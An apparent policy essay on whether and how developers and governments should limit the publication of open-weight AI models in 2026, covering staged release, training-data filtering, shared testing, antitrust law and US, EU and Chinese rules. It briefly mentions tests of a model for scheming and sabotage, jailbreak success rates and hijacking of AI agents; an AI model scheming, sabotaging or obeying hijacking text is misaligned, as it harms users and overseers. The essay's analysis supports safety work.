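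Despite the estimate, the author would not campaign against publishing such models. The author believes the greatest danger is a later loss of control over much more powerful AI, and puts the chance of that at roughly 30%. Open weights could reduce that danger by helping independent safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. One reader replied that these researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and worked mostly with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. This is a good objection because it suggests that developers could publish small models for research and withhold the largest ones without hindering safety work much. The author accepted that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use somewhat larger models over time.

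A delay also gives people time to react to what the leading models can do. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and argues that their developers could use that time to warn everyone else. For misuse by criminals, the essay argues that a small attack would probably serve as the warning and that governments would then act, because AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists so far have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero.

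The essay also gives the best objection to this. Attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before models become extremely dangerous. Suppose a serious attempt occurs once every two years on average, and models take one year to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous. The chance that nobody makes an attempt during that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, by the formula for waiting times. Both inputs are guesses, and the essay's author expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would lower the figure. But if the first serious attempt could come after the dangerous model is public, governments would have to prepare during the months gained by withholding, without having seen an attack.

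## What can developers do, alone or together?

A developer acting alone can make its own releases safer, but it cannot stop a rival from publishing a comparable model. An agreement could prevent publication only if every developer with such a model joined, and the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models do not belong to the main group through which American developers cooperate. Some measures are still worth taking even if a rival refuses to cooperate, because they make a dangerous release less likely or give defenders more time to prepare.

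### Widening access in steps

Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and explained its reasoning at the end of the month in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper bases the decision on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it.

The company tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens once someone removes its safeguards. It judges the ecosystem by whether those who would have to cope with misuse are prepared. Organisations must be able to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers must have developed ways to use AI to strengthen defences on a large scale.

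Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but anyone given access for that purpose could also misuse it. The company's answer is to widen access in steps. It can offer a monitored API, let customers retrain the model on the company's servers, or give vetted defenders early access. At each step it chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer using this method could refuse to publish a model in spring, then publish it in autumn because defences had improved.

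Inkling was well short of the frontier, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether it would add to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, since the model accepts images and sound and is easy to customise. This second question was sensible, because a model that is no better at chemistry than others could still be more help to someone who can show it a photograph of their equipment.

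The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also retrained its models to learn the worst they could do, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

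Inkling was an easy case, however, because Thinking Machines had found that the model added little to what was already public, so it hardly needed to ask whether defenders were ready. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were available at launch and that only the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, would come later, after testing. The method therefore describes how the company intends to treat stronger models more than how it treated Inkling.

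Staging a release costs a developer less than withholding the model, because customers can pay for hosted access before the weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from October 23 and published the weights in November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A rival can still shorten the time that staging gives defenders by publishing the weights of a comparable model first.

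### Leaving the dangerous skill out

Instead of delaying a model, a developer can try to publish one that never learned the dangerous skill, by removing the relevant material from the training data. This has an advantage over refusal training, because people who download the weights can't restore a skill the model never had.

The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. Tse and colleagues, who cite this and two similar studies, report that models trained on filtered data resist hostile retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool, so filtering protects less against a person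 who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

Hacking ability is harder to filter out because a model needs much the same skills to write good software. A developer can remove guides to building exploits from the training data, but a coding model still has to train on code.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how difficult it is to remove hacking ability by filtering training data. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and later practice tasks, while keeping general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July.

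Filtering did not seem to harm the model's other abilities much. Metro Libre reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. That helps Moonshot's customers, but a model that codes this well still has most of what an attacker needs.

These results support the view that filtering works better for biology, but the comparison is imperfect. The biology study used small models and tested whether the protection survived retraining. Moonshot's model is very large, nobody outside the company has verified its scores, and the scores don't show how quickly a skilled team could restore what the filter removed. GLM-5.3 makes this a concern because Z.ai achieved all of its improvement in hacking by further training an existing base model on suitable tasks. Thinking Machines hopes to filter out abilities that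 depend on specialised knowledge, but calls even this an open research question.

Tencent filtered the training data of Hy4, which it released on November 4. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company kept defensive material and removed content on exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and reverse engineering. Defenders also routinely do penetration testing and reverse engineering, so this kind of filtering makes a model less useful to the people it is meant to protect.

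Alibaba also reduced the offensive abilities of its recent models, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these changes to a Chinese proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. The proposal can't fully explain Moonshot's filtered model, which the company announced only a week after the government published the draft on October 16. A week is hardly enough time to filter the data and train a model of that size, though Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming.

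Xiaojian Li, who founded the security company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The alternatives look worse. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone the best such methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers are trying to confine a skill to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can publish the rest, but they have managed this only on a small scale.

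Filtering one model doesn't remove an ability from models that others have already published. Anyone who dislikes the limits of K3.1 Pro can download GLM-5.3, and attackers may not need even GLM-5.3. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. A developer that filters when others don't can still avoid making matters worse, and it keeps most of the benefits of publishing.

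### Agreeing on what to test

Developers can't easily learn from each other's safety tests if each developer assumes a different attacker. Suppose two companies each find that their model gives a "novice" little help with a biological weapon. The first tested biology students over a weekend, and the second tested people without scientific training over six months. Their conclusions sound the same, but neither company could rely on the other's result.

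Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they start testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, with defined levels for each. This would take little effort and make it harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Zhang leaves it to others to decide how much risk to accept.

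Özcan and colleagues want common standards for that decision too, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. They propose that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long to write. If one developer refuses to adopt a common test, the test is still useful to the others. Outsiders can also run it on that developer's model once the weights are public, though by then the result can only serve as a warning.

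### Telling each other what the tests found

The main channel for sharing such information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. In March 2025, its members signed an information-sharing agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers threats, "capabilities of concern", and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* explains that threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and that the capabilities are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

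The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear that sharing is voluntary. The Forum says its members have exchanged information in all these categories and improved their safeguards as a result, but outsiders can't check how much they shared or whether the information ever changed a decision to release a model.

In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of them publish weights, including OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Muse Spark Open). The list did not include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Mistral. If Anthropic had warned the other members about a dangerous ability in Mythos Preview, the warning would not have reached Z.ai through the Forum.

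The Forum would have trouble admitting the Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it to share information that helps them detect Chinese companies training models on their outputs without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. American companies would probably share less with each other if the companies they suspect of copying were also members.

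Sharing can still help a lot even if only some developers take part. Take the earlier example of five careful developers with a dangerous model, each with a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one publishes. If they pool their results and publish only when at least three of the five judge the model safe, the chance falls to about 6%.

If one developer refuses to cooperate and follows its own test, while the other four publish only if at least three of them agree, the chance of publication is about 22%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the developer that refused. Cooperation among the other four removes two-thirds of the danger, but only if the developers make independent mistakes and the one that refuses tests as carefully as the others. If it publishes regardless of its test results, cooperation among the other four achieves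 nothing.

Nvidia started a different kind of group in July 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies. Its members develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported that month's open letter in favour of open weights but did not join the alliance. The tools help defenders no matter who publishes the next model, so a developer's refusal to join harms the alliance less than it would harm an agreement on releases.

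Advance notice to defenders has the same advantage. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. An organisation that fixed those flaws became safer against every attacker, including those using another company's model. Z.ai could do this without anyone's agreement, and the effort went mainly into finding and reporting the flaws.

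### A framework from the publisher of GLM-5.3

In November 2026, three months after GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the most detailed proposal yet for how open-weight developers should decide whether to release a model. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model's danger by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining it, rather than by how it behaves as released. They would therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

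They then weigh that ability against where people might use the model, who might misuse it, and society's capacity to absorb the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the danger exceeds that capacity. The same model could be acceptable if companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable if they don't. This judgment is harder because published weights are available everywhere at once. For a pathogen that spreads across borders, a developer would have to consider the least prepared country, not its own.

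How closely a developer should examine a model depends on how it compares with the best closed models:

| Open-weight model compared with the best closed ones | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Ahead | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well behind | Simplified tests and self-governance by developers and users |

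The developer then places the model in one of three zones. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed, the model is green and the developer can publish the weights. If the model is yellow, the developer should restrict or stage its release, perhaps by allowing only approved users to download it. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should not publish it until they have re-evaluated it. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model, and to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

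This is hard to apply to GLM-5.3. Its scores at finding known flaws would warrant an outside audit, but it was a few months behind the best closed models at building exploits. The table has no row for a model in that position, although that is where the strongest open-weight models usually are.

Distance from the closed frontier is also a poor measure of danger. Whenever a closed developer announces a better model, every open-weight model falls further behind and qualifies for lighter scrutiny, though it can do as much harm as before. The best closed model may even be unavailable to the public, as Mythos Preview was. The red lines partly correct for this because they don't move with the frontier. DeepSeek's levels, by comparison, depend on the best open-weight model as well as the best closed ones.

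The framework is voluntary and doesn't commit Z.ai to any particular decision about its next model. It also gives a developer little protection against a careless rival. Tse and colleagues accept marginal risk as a measure, so one reckless release would make later ones easier to justify. Still, Z.ai, which made the most worrying release of 2026, has endorsed worst-case testing and the option of not publishing at all, so outsiders can judge its next release by those standards.

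### Why agreeing not to release is legally risky

In the United States, a company may decide on its own to withhold a model, but agreeing with a competitor that both will do so creates a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and companies that jointly keep a product off the market limit what customers can buy. The law firm Holland & Knight examined this problem after Dario Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. Its *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as competitors restricting output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

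Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that exchanging information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this meant details such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it, not prices, output or business plans. A developer can probably tell a rival that a certain jailbreak works. If the developer also proposes that both wait until March to release their models, the 2014 statement no longer clearly covers the conversation.

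Even advance notice could be awkward, because a release date is part of a company's business plans. A developer can reduce this problem by announcing the date publicly, as Moonshot did when it promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4.

Legal uncertainty may prevent useful work that the law would allow. According to Just Security, company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Lawfare suggests that they may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention. Testing by another developer would be far more useful before a release, when the model's developer can still change its mind.

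Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can talk about safety under existing law but would have more reason to want a waiver if the talks led to a joint promise to delay.

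FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

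This objection is serious because a safety threshold can also keep out competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a rival's model may go on sale. It also cites an argument that Project Glasswing could break the Sherman Act because its members share sensitive information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Thresholds set by people who don't sell models would avoid much of this problem.

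Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American models. By September it had become part of an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. As described, the exemption would cover sharing warnings but not agreeing to withhold a model.

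A broader exemption would do little about open weights. The American companies most likely to use it already keep their best weights private, so an agreement among them not to publish would change almost nothing. Such an agreement would matter only if Chinese and European developers also joined, and they would need to consider their own countries' laws.

### Trading an exemption for open releases

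*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes a condition on the exemption that the labs want. Any lab using it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs could then cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and copying of their models, and the public would get American models to build on.

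The institute is chiefly worried about Chinese influence. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute argues that developers can't plan around American open releases because these are voluntary and irregular. It also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models. That comparison is little evidence of how published weights would be misused, since anyone can strip the refusals from an American model too. Resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider tricks a user's AI agent into working against the user, is a better argument. Users want to keep that protection, and gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

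The Manhattan Institute admits that a suitable model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. It believes that a narrow range of models qualifies. For some skills, there may be none. After GLM-5.3, an American model would have to be very good at finding and exploiting flaws to win over security teams, and an honest evaluator might fail it for that reason. *Position* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty with a related proposal to require leading labs to release small versions of their models after a specified delay. These would serve research without competing for customers.

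A release schedule also puts pressure on evaluators. If customers and politicians expect a model in June, an evaluator will need considerable independence to fail it in May. Each release is another chance to pass a model that should have failed, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The trade also makes cooperation on safety depend on an unrelated condition. A lab that considers all its recent models too dangerous to publish might have the most important warnings to share, but would lose its legal protection for sharing them unless the evaluators agreed that the models were too dangerous. If Lehane is right that the labs can already discuss safety without a waiver, the exemption may not be enough to persuade them to publish anything.

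## What can governments do?

A government, unlike a rival company, can order a developer to wait, but its orders rarely bind companies in other countries. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 from China on August 28, 2026, and only the Chinese government could have directly forbidden this. Other governments could have tried to slow the company down beforehand or to limit what people did with the model afterwards. GLM-5.3 was the year's closest published counterpart to a withheld model, so a good test of each option is whether it would have changed that model's publication or the consequences.

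### The June order on Anthropic's models

A government can quickly cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own staff abroad and that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of US export law on AI models rather than chips.

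CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the whole order on June 30. The 18-day order secured lasting cooperation from Anthropic, which had agreed by then to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

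This was possible because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could switch off. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the order, the Commerce Department had no similar way to cut off access. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Wang (2026) explain that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

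Such an order can make matters worse if customers move from a monitored model to an equally capable one that nobody monitors. Anthropic said that the jailbreak behind the order exposed only minor weaknesses, and that other available models had comparable ones. But GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than Mythos 5, so in June the order kept a stronger tool from the people it covered. By September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, the same order would have kept much less from them.

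If the order had still been in force in August, Z.ai could still have published GLM-5.3 on the same day, and would probably have had more customers.

### A testing programme without the open-weight models

In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The administration had finished the details by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, White House officials told American companies in a closed meeting on August 4 that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The article adds that the framework may stay private. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White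 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe the exemption without limiting it to China. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exemption also covers an American company that publishes weights.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the meeting and published the weights two weeks later. The programme is voluntary, so Z.ai could have declined to submit the model even if the programme had included Chinese models, but an invitation could still have been useful. The American and British institutes had apparently tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and the two weeks before Z.ai published its weights left time for similar work. CAISI instead published its results for GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the release. Software maintainers could have learned from an earlier result what was coming, even if Z.ai had ignored it.

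Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposes binding rules. He said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it became law. This is a reasonable worry about a law that fixes a particular test or score. It applies much less to a law that requires developers to give their models to evaluators, who can update their tests without changing the law. Amodei has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, so the exemption was a setback for him.

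### Bills in Congress

Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the next day, and the bill passed a House subcommittee on September 1. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models gain users and to publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries". The assessments would cover censorship, the security of users' data, safeguards against misuse, and any help the models give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Evans's own account, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), does not mention any limit on publishing or downloading weights.

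The Act would therefore not have changed GLM-5.3's publication. Official assessments could steer careful companies away from a model with poor safeguards, but an attacker may choose a model after reading that it rarely refuses requests. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill of a double standard because it promotes open models from one country while publicising the risks of those from another. The complaint is partly fair, since a model's dangers do not depend on its developer's nationality. A more useful law would assess American open-weight models in the same way.

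Senators have discussed a much stronger measure. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The government could then stop an American developer from publishing a model, but not Z.ai. It might, however, be able to order American companies not to distribute or host GLM-5.3.

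### Do state laws reach foreign publishers?

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. According to FedScoop, it would prevent states from regulating how companies develop frontier models but would let them regulate models already in use. That division is unfortunate for open weights because a developer loses most of its control over a model by publishing it, whereas it can still correct a hosted model after deployment.

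New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it can apply to foreign developers. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

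GLM-5.3 almost certainly falls short of the first condition. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), the model uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, or about 240 billion operations per token. To reach 10^26 operations, Z.ai would have needed about 417 trillion tokens, which is implausibly many. GLM-5.3 became good at hacking through practice on a fairly modest base model, and a threshold based on total computing power does not detect that kind of improvement well.

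Enforcement would also be a problem. A state court can fine a company that has staff, customers or assets in the state, but it has little power over one that only uploads a file. Z.ai sells through American cloud companies, so a state might have some influence over it. Even then, the RAISE Act would have produced a published framework and incident reports rather than a ban.

Other states could demand more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with civil penalties for non-compliance. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Testing every six months suits a hosted model because its developer can still change it in response, but only a test before release can prevent harm from published weights.

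### Slowing down the next model

American controls on computing power can affect a foreign developer before it has a model to publish. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already rent to these companies must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

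VOA relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company might need more than a year between major releases, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. These sources are anonymous, and companies miss deadlines for many reasons. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, up from three to six, if American companies also stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs.

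The rule would probably have had less effect on GLM-5.3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on computing power mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. GLM-5.3 skipped that stage by reusing the base model of GLM-5.2. Chan expects measures against unauthorised copying to affect the training that follows pretraining sooner. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted copying by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai. Nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from such copying, so nobody can say how long stronger protection would have delayed it.

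Restricting chips can also encourage companies to publish weights. A company short of chips cannot easily train its next model while serving millions of customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists this among the reasons Chinese companies publish weights, since users then run the models on their own machines. Cheung and Wang likewise describe open release as a deliberate response to the shortage. Chip restrictions can therefore delay a dangerous model but also give its developer a stronger reason to publish it. Whether the delay is worth the added risk of publication depends on how defenders use those months.

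Other trade measures have less effect on weights. Americans need a licence to send certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the US Entity List. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the government had not used the list to punish Chinese open-weight developers for copying American models. Z.ai, listed since January 2025 under its former name Zhipu, still published GLM-5.3. The list restricts what Americans may supply to Z.ai, but does not stop them from downloading its published weights.

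### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The company must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights and the relevant technical details under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

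GLM-5.3 probably does not qualify for the exemption. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that restrict who may use a model or on what scale, and Z.ai's licence places such restrictions on very large companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash could qualify because it is released under the plain MIT licence.

The exemption ends in any case when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. Public documentation makes a model easier to understand but does not reduce the harm it could do. The developer of such a model therefore has to test it, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act's preamble adds that a developer may find it harder to comply after releasing a model openly.

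The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. By the earlier arithmetic, GLM-5.3 would cross this line at about 42 trillion tokens, including its later training. Large modern training runs use that many tokens, so GLM-5.3 may be slightly above or below the line. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Designation would suit GLM-5.3 better than a count of operations.

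On August 2, 2026, twelve days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

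These powers could have made a difference before publication. Z.ai wants foreign customers, so a request from Brussels during its two-week delay could have led to more testing or a longer wait. After publication, Z.ai could still have blocked downloads from Europe and stopped selling hosted access there, and reputable European companies would have hesitated to build on a withdrawn model. But anyone in the EU with a copy on a private server could have kept using it. People outside the EU could also have kept using the model, and any of them could have sent a copy to someone inside.

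A market restriction can reduce ordinary business use, official updates and easy access, but most of the people who obey it were using the model harmlessly.

### What binds Chinese developers

China's rules on publishing weights matter most here because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. By late 2026, only some of what officials and scholars had said about open weights was binding.

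| Measure | Status | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Cover services for the public in China, not weights published abroad |
| Registration of technology exports (October 16, 2026) | Binding, as an interim measure | Companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before they make them |
| Additions to the list of controlled exports | Draft, open for comment until November 15 | Would ban some exports and require licences for others, with easy approval for open-source releases |
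| Safety framework and warnings from standards committees | Guidance | Advise developers to control misuse and loss of control |
| Three levels of control for open models | Scholars' proposal | Would keep the most sensitive models from open release |

The guidance describes the dangers more bluntly than the binding rules do, as the standards committee's September warning about loss of control showed. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, recommends ways to manage such risks. But a company does not break a law just by publishing a worrying model against the framework's advice. Ding and Anderson report that in early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, so some of the advice may become firmer.

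The Chinese government's power extends beyond its formal rules, however. Webster points out that Beijing can use legal or other means to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. He concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He wrote before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, but the same reasoning applies to them.

### Is Beijing moving towards tighter control?

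Cheung and Wang argued in mid-August that China was converging on "tiered governance". At a May meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court, the law professor Chen Bing proposed that companies should only have to file paperwork for basic open technology. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including those whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

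China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

One reason to expect Beijing to keep supporting open release is that China benefits from it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chip makers adapt their products to them. It also helps Chinese developers reach American customers who, as Li Zixuan of Z.ai put it, "just don't accept your API". Government offices, banks and the armed forces in China can run a published model offline without depending on a foreign supplier.

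A senior Z.ai engineer gave Cheung and Wang a further reason. The engineer said that few people have the hardware to use the largest models in a way that threatens China, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This argument is reassuring for a government concerned about rival states, but less so for a company with unpatched software, because a criminal group can rent enough chips for an attack.

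President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July supports both readings. The Wire China (2026) quotes his call to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Webster notes that Xi then spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger one.

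### What the October draft would have meant for GLM-5.3

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 that would be banned and 26 that would need a licence. Registration started at once, which had not happened with any earlier draft. ChinaTalk thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

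Descriptions of the thresholds for large models differ. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", which includes information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. If that is right, a developer could avoid these tests by keeping such data out of training.

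GLM-5.3 has well under two trillion weights and probably needed far fewer than 10^26 operations, so only its ranking could put it over one of these thresholds. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size limit, although it was far worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. A rule based on size would therefore have led to more scrutiny of the less dangerous model.

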